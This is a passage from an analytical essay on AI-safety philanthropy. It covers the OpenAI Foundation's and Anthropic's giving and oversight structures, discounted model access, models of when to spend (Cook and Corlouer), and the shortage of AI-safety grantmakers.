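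Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action goes further, because the group campaigns for AI regulation. But Anthropic already supported much of what the group wanted, and rules that bind every developer may burden Anthropic less than its rivals. A harder test would be a grant to people seeking a rule that the donor's company publicly opposes. Neither company's philanthropy seems to have publicly made such a grant. The Public Benefit Fund is unlikely to make one, since Anthropic has ruled out using its shares for lobbying or political giving.

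A company-linked donor can reduce its conflict of interest by giving up control of the money before the work it funds produces results. For example, the OpenAI Foundation could permanently endow an independent testing organisation with $500 million, about 0.3% of the foundation's assets. If the organisation held ordinary investments instead of OpenAI shares and spent 4% of the endowment each year, its annual budget would be $20 million. OpenAI could not punish an unwelcome report by refusing to renew a grant.

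Pooled funds offer weaker protection against donor influence. The Alignment Project has several corporate donors, and a British government institute runs it, so no single company chooses the researchers. But if every large donor is an AI company, the fund's managers may still avoid projects that all the companies dislike. Even a small share of independent money is useful because it gives rejected applicants somewhere else to apply.

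The foundation could also sell more of its OpenAI shares and buy other assets. If it sold half, the law in the example would cost it $0.7 billion instead of $1.4 billion. It would miss some of the gain if OpenAI kept growing. But its formal control of the company depends on its right to appoint directors, not on the size of its stake.

### Whether oversight matters more than grants

The OpenAI Foundation's control over OpenAI may be more valuable than anything the foundation can buy. When OpenAI restructured, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the company's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. The foundation's safety committee can require the company to reduce a risk and can stop a release.

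Even a small effect of this kind could outweigh a large grant. The grant in an earlier example reduced the chance of catastrophe by a hundredth of a percentage point. If the committee prevented a release that would have added a tenth of a point, it would do as much good as ten such grants and spend almost none of the foundation's budget. These numbers are invented, but no outside donor can order the company to stop a release, however much it gives.

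A right to intervene helps only if directors use it. At the time of the restructuring, the foundation and the company had the same directors, except that Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who leads the safety committee, sat only on the foundation's board. Someone who approves a product plan as a company director may find it hard to object to it as a foundation director. OpenAI held back its largest training run in August 2026, but it isn't clear how much the foundation influenced that decision.

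The foundation can afford both oversight and grants, because oversight needs little money. For a board that takes the mission seriously, hiring 20 senior researchers to advise the safety committee may be the best value for money available. At up to $1 million each, they would take at most 2% of the foundation's planned $1 billion in annual spending. They could check the company's claims before a release and report directly to directors who have no role in the company.

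Anthropic's main oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is separate from its philanthropy. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors, though one of the four seats needs additional approval. The founders' votes decide the other three. According to Zinner, the trust has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when the company filed its prospectus. Trustees choose new trustees and serve renewable one-year terms.

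This gives the trust more formal power over Anthropic than the Public Benefit Fund could have as a subsidiary. But the directors face heavy commercial pressure because Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of this falls due in the year after September 2026. The public offering and accompanying private share sale raised about $117 billion after costs, so the company can afford a short delay, but a long one would leave it paying for computers it could not fully use. Judging Anthropic therefore requires looking at what the trust's directors do when safety conflicts with those payments, as well as at the company's philanthropy.

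### Discounted access to models

When AI companies offer free or discounted access to their models, it is difficult to separate their philanthropy from their business. OpenAI's 14 policy projects share $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits, valued at list prices, for its own models. Researchers can spend the credits only on OpenAI's products, not on an assistant's salary.

OpenAI's $1 billion Daybreak offer of discounted model access raises the same problem on a much larger scale. Its face value equals everything the OpenAI Foundation planned to spend in a year. Suppose, as an invented example, that users take up only half the offer and that serving them costs OpenAI 30% of the list price, or $150 million. If those users would otherwise have bought a third of that access at full price, OpenAI also loses about $167 million in sales, but it would have spent $50 million serving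 them anyway. Its net sacrifice is then about $267 million. The true sacrifice could be larger or smaller.

The value to recipients can be different again. A hospital that gets access to Daybreak, part of OpenAI's cybersecurity work, might find a serious flaw in its network before criminals do, and could gain far more than the access cost OpenAI. A hospital with no engineer to fix the flaws a model finds would get more from a $100,000 grant to hire one. A donor choosing between access and a grant should consider what the hospital can do with the help, and use the discount only as a rough guide to cost.

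Discounts can also leave users dependent on one supplier. If a water company builds its defences around OpenAI's models, it may have to pay whatever OpenAI charges when the offer ends. The OpenAI Foundation's community grants avoid this because they don't tie recipients to OpenAI's tools. OpenAI could reduce the problem for Daybreak users by guaranteeing prices for several years and helping them move to other systems.

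Giving defenders early access to OpenAI's more capable models may not count as philanthropy. The models can also help attackers, so early access may simply be part of releasing them responsibly. The access is useful and belongs in an account of who is protecting society against AI's risks, but it shouldn't reduce what the foundation gives for cybersecurity. It also can't replace independent testing, which OpenAI would have to let outsiders do even when the results might delay a sale.

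## Whether to spend now or later

The OpenAI Foundation plans to give away $1 billion a year, about 0.6% of its assets. It might do more good by giving away far more now, or by keeping its shares while they grow and giving more later. Any donor with money left at the end of the year has the same choice.

### When waiting a year pays

Suppose a donor's assets grow by r a year, while the good that a dollar's work achieves falls by d. After a year, each dollar has become 1 + r dollars, and each of those does 1 − d times as much good. Waiting pays if

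(1 + r)(1 − d) > 1

If the assets grow by 20% and the work loses 10% of its value, the donor gains 8% by waiting, because 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. If the work loses 20% of its value, the result is 0.96, so the donor should spend now. With 20% growth, the two choices are equal when the work loses 16.7% of its value.

The rule applies to one dollar at a time. Each extra dollar spent in a year achieves less than the one before, so a donor should rarely move the whole budget to the better year.

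Estimating d is much harder than estimating r. Safety research loses value if dangerous systems arrive before researchers finish it, or if a new organisation misses a year of hiring and learning. But delay can also help, because researchers find out which problems matter and AI agents have already made some routine alignment experiments cheaper. For such experiments d could be negative, which would be a second reason to wait.

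### Cook and Corlouer's model

Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a fuller model, in which one funder controls all the money set aside for AI risk. Each year the funder can buy research, which includes technical knowledge and trained people, or influence over how others develop AGI. The rest of the money, M, stays invested:

M′ = rM − x_R − x_I

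Here M′ is the yearly change in M, and x_R and x_I are spending on research and influence. Cook and Corlouer set r at 20%, falling to 8.5% over about ten years. With their best guesses, the stock of research, R, changes by

R′ = x_R^0.3 − 0.03R

Doubling a year's spending buys only 23% more new research, and 3% of existing research goes out of date each year. Returns diminish faster for influence, which loses half its value in under three years and costs more as other groups compete for it.

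Research and influence together determine preparedness, S. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance that it goes well is

Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(S − S₀)))

where l and S₀ reflect how hard the problem is. This is an S-shaped curve, so extra preparedness helps most in the middle and little at either end. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

U = ∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−0.02t) dt

where p(t) is the probability density for AGI arriving at time t. The last term gives later success about 2% less weight each year, mainly because another disaster might make the work useless first.

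The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030.

| Difficulty, and chance of success if AGI had come in 2022 | Median AGI date 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 25% | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium, 10% | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard, 4% | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

A harder problem raises the best spending rate if AGI is near, because the funder has to spend fast to reach the steep part of the curve in time. If AGI is far away, a harder problem lowers the best rate, because the funder can save until it can afford to get there.

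Cook and Corlouer thought funders were spending 3% or less. Compared with a constant 4%, the best schedule raised U by 39% for a medium problem and a 2030 median, but by less than 2% for a hard problem and a 2050 median. When they allowed for uncertainty about nearly all the inputs, the best constant rate was only 4–6% a year, and the best two-stage schedule was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. These results came from few simulations, but they are a better guide than the 35% figure for a donor who doesn't know which row or column is right.

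The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he gave some of them little more than five minutes' thought. It leaves out research that others pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that influence can't delay AGI and that returns to spending stay the same over time, even though funders were already short of staff to vet projects.

Cook and Corlouer also tried a second model, in which the funder builds up skills and trust and then uses them in a burst of direct work. In this model, the greatest effort began after the most likely date for AGI, because the funder's capacity was still growing faster than the chance of AGI was falling. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* thought this result was so counterintuitive that it might be a reason to reject the model.

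Another objection is that these models give no value to money left over after AGI arrives, which makes early spending look better. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives leftover money some value and still finds that a donor who expects AGI sooner should spend faster. That conclusion is therefore more reliable than any of the percentages.

### How forecasts have moved

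Cook and Corlouer took their middle date from the forecasting website Metaculus, where the median forecast for AGI was 2040 in October 2022. By July 2026, the median was October 2032. The median wait had fallen from about 17 years to about six, which is closer to the eight years in Cook and Corlouer's 2030 column.

The simple rule can account for this change. A 50% chance of AGI within 17 years corresponds to a chance of about 4% each year, and a 50% chance within six years to about 11%. If safety work has no value once AGI arrives, d is at least 11% under the six-year forecast, and a donor whose investments grow by 8.5% a year should spend now. For a donor whose shares grow by 20% a year, the result is still 1.07, so waiting is still better unless the work loses about another 6% of its value each year for other reasons.

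Other forecasters expect AGI much later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which uses a more demanding definition of AGI, gives a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century.

Donors may not need to resolve this disagreement. Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared two forecasts, with medians of 2027 and 2039. A funder that was nearly certain of the wrong forecast would gain roughly 20–40% by switching to the right one and changing its plans. But changing its confidence in either forecast by less than ten percentage points barely changed the best schedule.

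Coefficient Giving expects many new donors and wants organisations to be ready for them. Because organisations need time to hire and plan, it considers money received today worth more than money arriving in two years. This reason for spending soon depends less on when AGI arrives.

### The risk in one company's shares

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the effective altruism movement had $32.3 billion available. More than half of it, $17 billion, belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed within weeks of the estimate's publication. People who had left jobs to start AI safety projects then had to compete with many more applicants for the remaining grants.

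A high average return can hide this risk. Suppose a company's shares are equally likely to double or halve in a year, so that on average they gain 25%. If these shares are a field's only source of money, and each doubling of spending does the same amount of good, waiting gains nothing on average, because the gain from doubling only cancels the loss from halving. If the work would also be less valuable later, waiting is a mistake. A small donor in a field with many other funders can give more weight to the average return.

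AI shares have a further drawback for AI safety donors. They would probably rise most if AI advanced very fast, leaving the least time to spend the money. Donors can reduce both problems by selling the shares now and holding other investments until they find good grants.

### The case for tens of billions a year

In *$1 billion is not enough*, a forum post from March 2026, David Manheim argues that the OpenAI Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars a year. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year. This rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, but 5% of its assets would be more than $8 billion.

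Manheim thinks the foundation should spend faster whatever happens to OpenAI. If the company keeps growing through ordinary improvements to its products, the foundation will gain money faster than it gives it away. If the company builds AI that transforms the world, the foundation will be richer but irrelevant. If OpenAI's value crashes, the money will be gone.

A commenter replied that a charity would rather have $10,000 in six years than $100 today. At that growth rate, $150 billion would become $15 trillion in six years. Giving away $20 billion at the end of each year would reduce the final sum by only about 11%, to $13.3 trillion. The last $1.7 trillion of a $15 trillion budget would do far less good per dollar than the first $20 billion, so even a donor who expects such fast growth has reason to spend a good deal now.

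Manheim would spend this money mainly on health and poverty programmes rather than AI safety. He thinks the company should pay for alignment and the foundation should insist on it. The programmes he would fund include GiveWell's recommended charities, which he says can save a life for around $5,000, and GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor people. He also suggests reviewing more than $20 billion of programmes cut by USAID, the American aid agency, and funding the best half. Some of those cuts show how much can be lost by waiting, since d is close to 100% when a working clinic is about to lose its staff.

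The main critic in the comments thought it practically impossible to give away $10 billion productively. Data on cost-effectiveness are sparse, few people can interpret them well, and a new foundation may not recognise those people when hiring. Billions of dollars also attract fraud. The critic would bet against finding enough reasonably vetted projects that save lives for $10,000 each.

Manheim replied that the foundation could hire people with track records from the Gates Foundation or USAID, as it had already hired Trefethen from Coefficient. He would also accept more waste, since keeping it to 0.1% takes far more effort than keeping it below 10%. Accepting more waste is reasonable in an emergency, because a $10 billion programme that wasted a tenth of its money would still spend $9 billion as intended, far more than a $1 billion programme that wasted nothing.

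But when the critic pressed him, Manheim agreed that there was no ready-made way to give away $25 billion well. He estimated that GiveWell and GiveDirectly could take $2–3 billion immediately. This estimate shows that the foundation could at least have doubled its first year's budget, but it doesn't support giving tens of billions a year without several years of preparation.

Another commenter proposed that the foundation publicly commit to raising its annual giving to 5% of its assets by 2028. Starting from $1 billion in 2026, it would have to nearly triple its giving two years in a row. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants were on course to triple in 2026, but from a much smaller base. Its giving across all causes grew by just over 50% in 2025. If a foundation starting at $1 billion increased its giving by 50% a year, it would take nearly six years to reach $10 billion.

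### Whether there are enough grantmakers

GiveWell can't use money meant for alignment or governance, and funders in those fields say they lack staff. Coefficient Giving wrote in a job advertisement in spring 2026, "Our biggest bottleneck is people, not funding."

The estimate of 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide comes from *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Hazell, 2026), whose author had just left Coefficient's governance team. Hazell says he spent 20 minutes on the estimate and has low confidence in it. Including programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs raises it to 70–90. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also puts the number at a few dozen, but this may not be an independent count.

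The shortage of grantmakers doesn't depend on their exact number. Independent funders expected to commit $1.3–1.6 billion to AI safety in 2026, or $22–53 million for each of 30 to 60 grantmakers. Even with 90 grantmakers, each would have to place at least $14 million.

A related claim is that three investigators on Coefficient's technical team placed $140 million in grants in 2025. The amount is about right, because the claim dates from late November and Coefficient later reported $157 million for the full year. Coefficient's published totals don't confirm the headcount. The team reportedly tripled in size during the year, so three is more likely the year-end headcount than the average. Three people placing $140 million would average about $47 million each, though other staff also had to approve the grants.

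The growth of the technical team is good evidence that it had been short of staff. Its grants more than tripled in 2025, roughly in line with its staff, and the team judged that their quality stayed about the same. If the main shortage had been of good projects, quality should have fallen as the team grew. But the team was rating its own grants, and it may be years before anyone knows how useful the research was.

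Grantmakers also help create projects to fund. Jake Mendel, who wrote *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, spends most of his time trying to get better proposals, for example by pitching research ideas to promising scientists. Others look for founders for organisations they think should exist. This work takes much longer per dollar than renewing a successful grant. Coefficient paused its call for governance proposals partly to free staff for such work, and Hazell saw plausible applications wait too long or fail because nobody had time to assess them.

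Some readers of *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* doubted that grantmakers were in short supply. The writer Scott Alexander named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient needed more staff to fund them. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses temporary grantmakers, who work for a month or two, to distribute millions of dollars.

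Muehlhauser replied that an organisation may want money from other donors to avoid depending on Coefficient, or may have plans that are good but below Coefficient's bar. It may also have found new uses for money soon after its last grant, or still be waiting for a review. Only the last two reasons come from a shortage of staff time. The first is a need for more donors, and the second follows from where Coefficient sets its bar.

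Another commenter estimated that there were about 28 full-time AI safety workers for each grantmaker, which seems manageable. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that the comparison should be with everyone who could work in the field if funded. That is fair, but nobody has counted those people, and funders who are hiring have an incentive to stress the shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient could probably spend more money well if it had more staff, and somewhat more with its current staff if it lowered its bar for grants.

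Hiring grantmakers would expose other shortages. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports a lack of people with both technical and policy skills, experienced political operators, and senior managers who know the field. Grantmakers can search for founders, but they can't make up for the years of experience a founder lacks.

### Placing more money with few staff

Funders can save staff time by making bigger decisions. A typical grant from Coefficient Giving now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute took 12 days from the first conversation. Kairos, which supports university groups and other routes into AI safety, received $50 million for two years. It had doubled in six months and planned to double again in the next six. If it does, at most a quarter of its staff will have been there for at least a year,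 so a funder needs to watch how such an organisation copes with growth.

Regranting takes the opposite approach and gives many outsiders small budgets of their own. On Manifund, four regrantors contributed $115,000 of the $135,000 that Apart Research, a research and training group, had raised for one appeal. Regrantors can use knowledge that a foundation's staff lack, and one person's mistake affects little of the money. But regranting is better for finding new people than for spending very large sums, because placing $100 million at $115,000 a project would take about 870 projects.

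Organisations can spend large sums on computing without hiring many people. In the Hugging Face investigation, access to AI models would have cost far more than the investigators' labour. The number of researchers with experiments worth running limits this spending.

A prize spares the funder from choosing among proposals beforehand. The plan to spend billions on media and elections also includes billion-dollar prizes for central technical problems. A prize for detecting deception would need a test that contestants couldn't exploit, whereas mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct. Entrants also pay their own costs until they win, so prizes favour those who already have money and computers. Small prizes for finding specific failures are more practical than one huge prize for solving alignment.

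An endowment commits a lot of money in one decision, but most of the spending happens later. If it pays out 4% a year, a $500 million endowment funds $20 million of work a year, or $120 million over six years. If the recipient could spend the principal too, it would have more than $83 million a year over those six years. A donor who expects AGI in about six years should therefore usually prefer a large grant that the recipient can spend down, and keep endowments for work that needs protection from its funders, such as independent testing.

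Funders can also train more grantmakers. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* advertises a fellowship in which participants investigate grants and interview experts, with Mendel as a mentor. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* (Kim, 2026) describes work on a BlueDot course for beginners. Part-time reviewers could help sooner, since public science funders already rely on them. But many of the best-qualified reviewers work for possible grantees or AI companies.

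### Different purposes need different timing

A foundation can fund different kinds of work on different schedules. Alignment work that must be ready before powerful systems arrive, such as monitoring and tests for sabotage, has a high d and should get money early. Routine training experiments can wait if AI agents will soon do them more cheaply. Basic theory also needs early money, because researchers may take years to find out whether an idea works.

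In governance, how much a dollar achieves can change sharply within months. A donor can pay for drafting and expert staff every year while keeping a reserve for when a good bill has a real chance of passing. The reserve should be in cash or bonds, because an AI accident that makes legislators act might also lower the price of AI shares. The donor also needs to decide beforehand who can release the money, since a board that meets every three months may miss the vote.

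For direct help to workers, d may be negative. A wage-insurance payment does more good once people are losing jobs and staff can see who needs it. If assets grow by 8.5% and the help becomes 10% more valuable over the year, the rule gives 1.085 × 1.1 = 1.19, so waiting is better. This is a reason to delay large payments, but it doesn't justify ignoring people who have already lost work.

Trials have to start early because their results take years. The American wage-insurance study followed earnings for four years, so a similar trial that enrolled people in 2027 would not have full results until 2031. Economists also need to start measuring wages, hiring and job tasks now, so that they know what these looked like before AI changed them. Payroll companies may still have old records in five years, but by then it will be too late to survey workers about which tasks they were doing by hand in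 2027.
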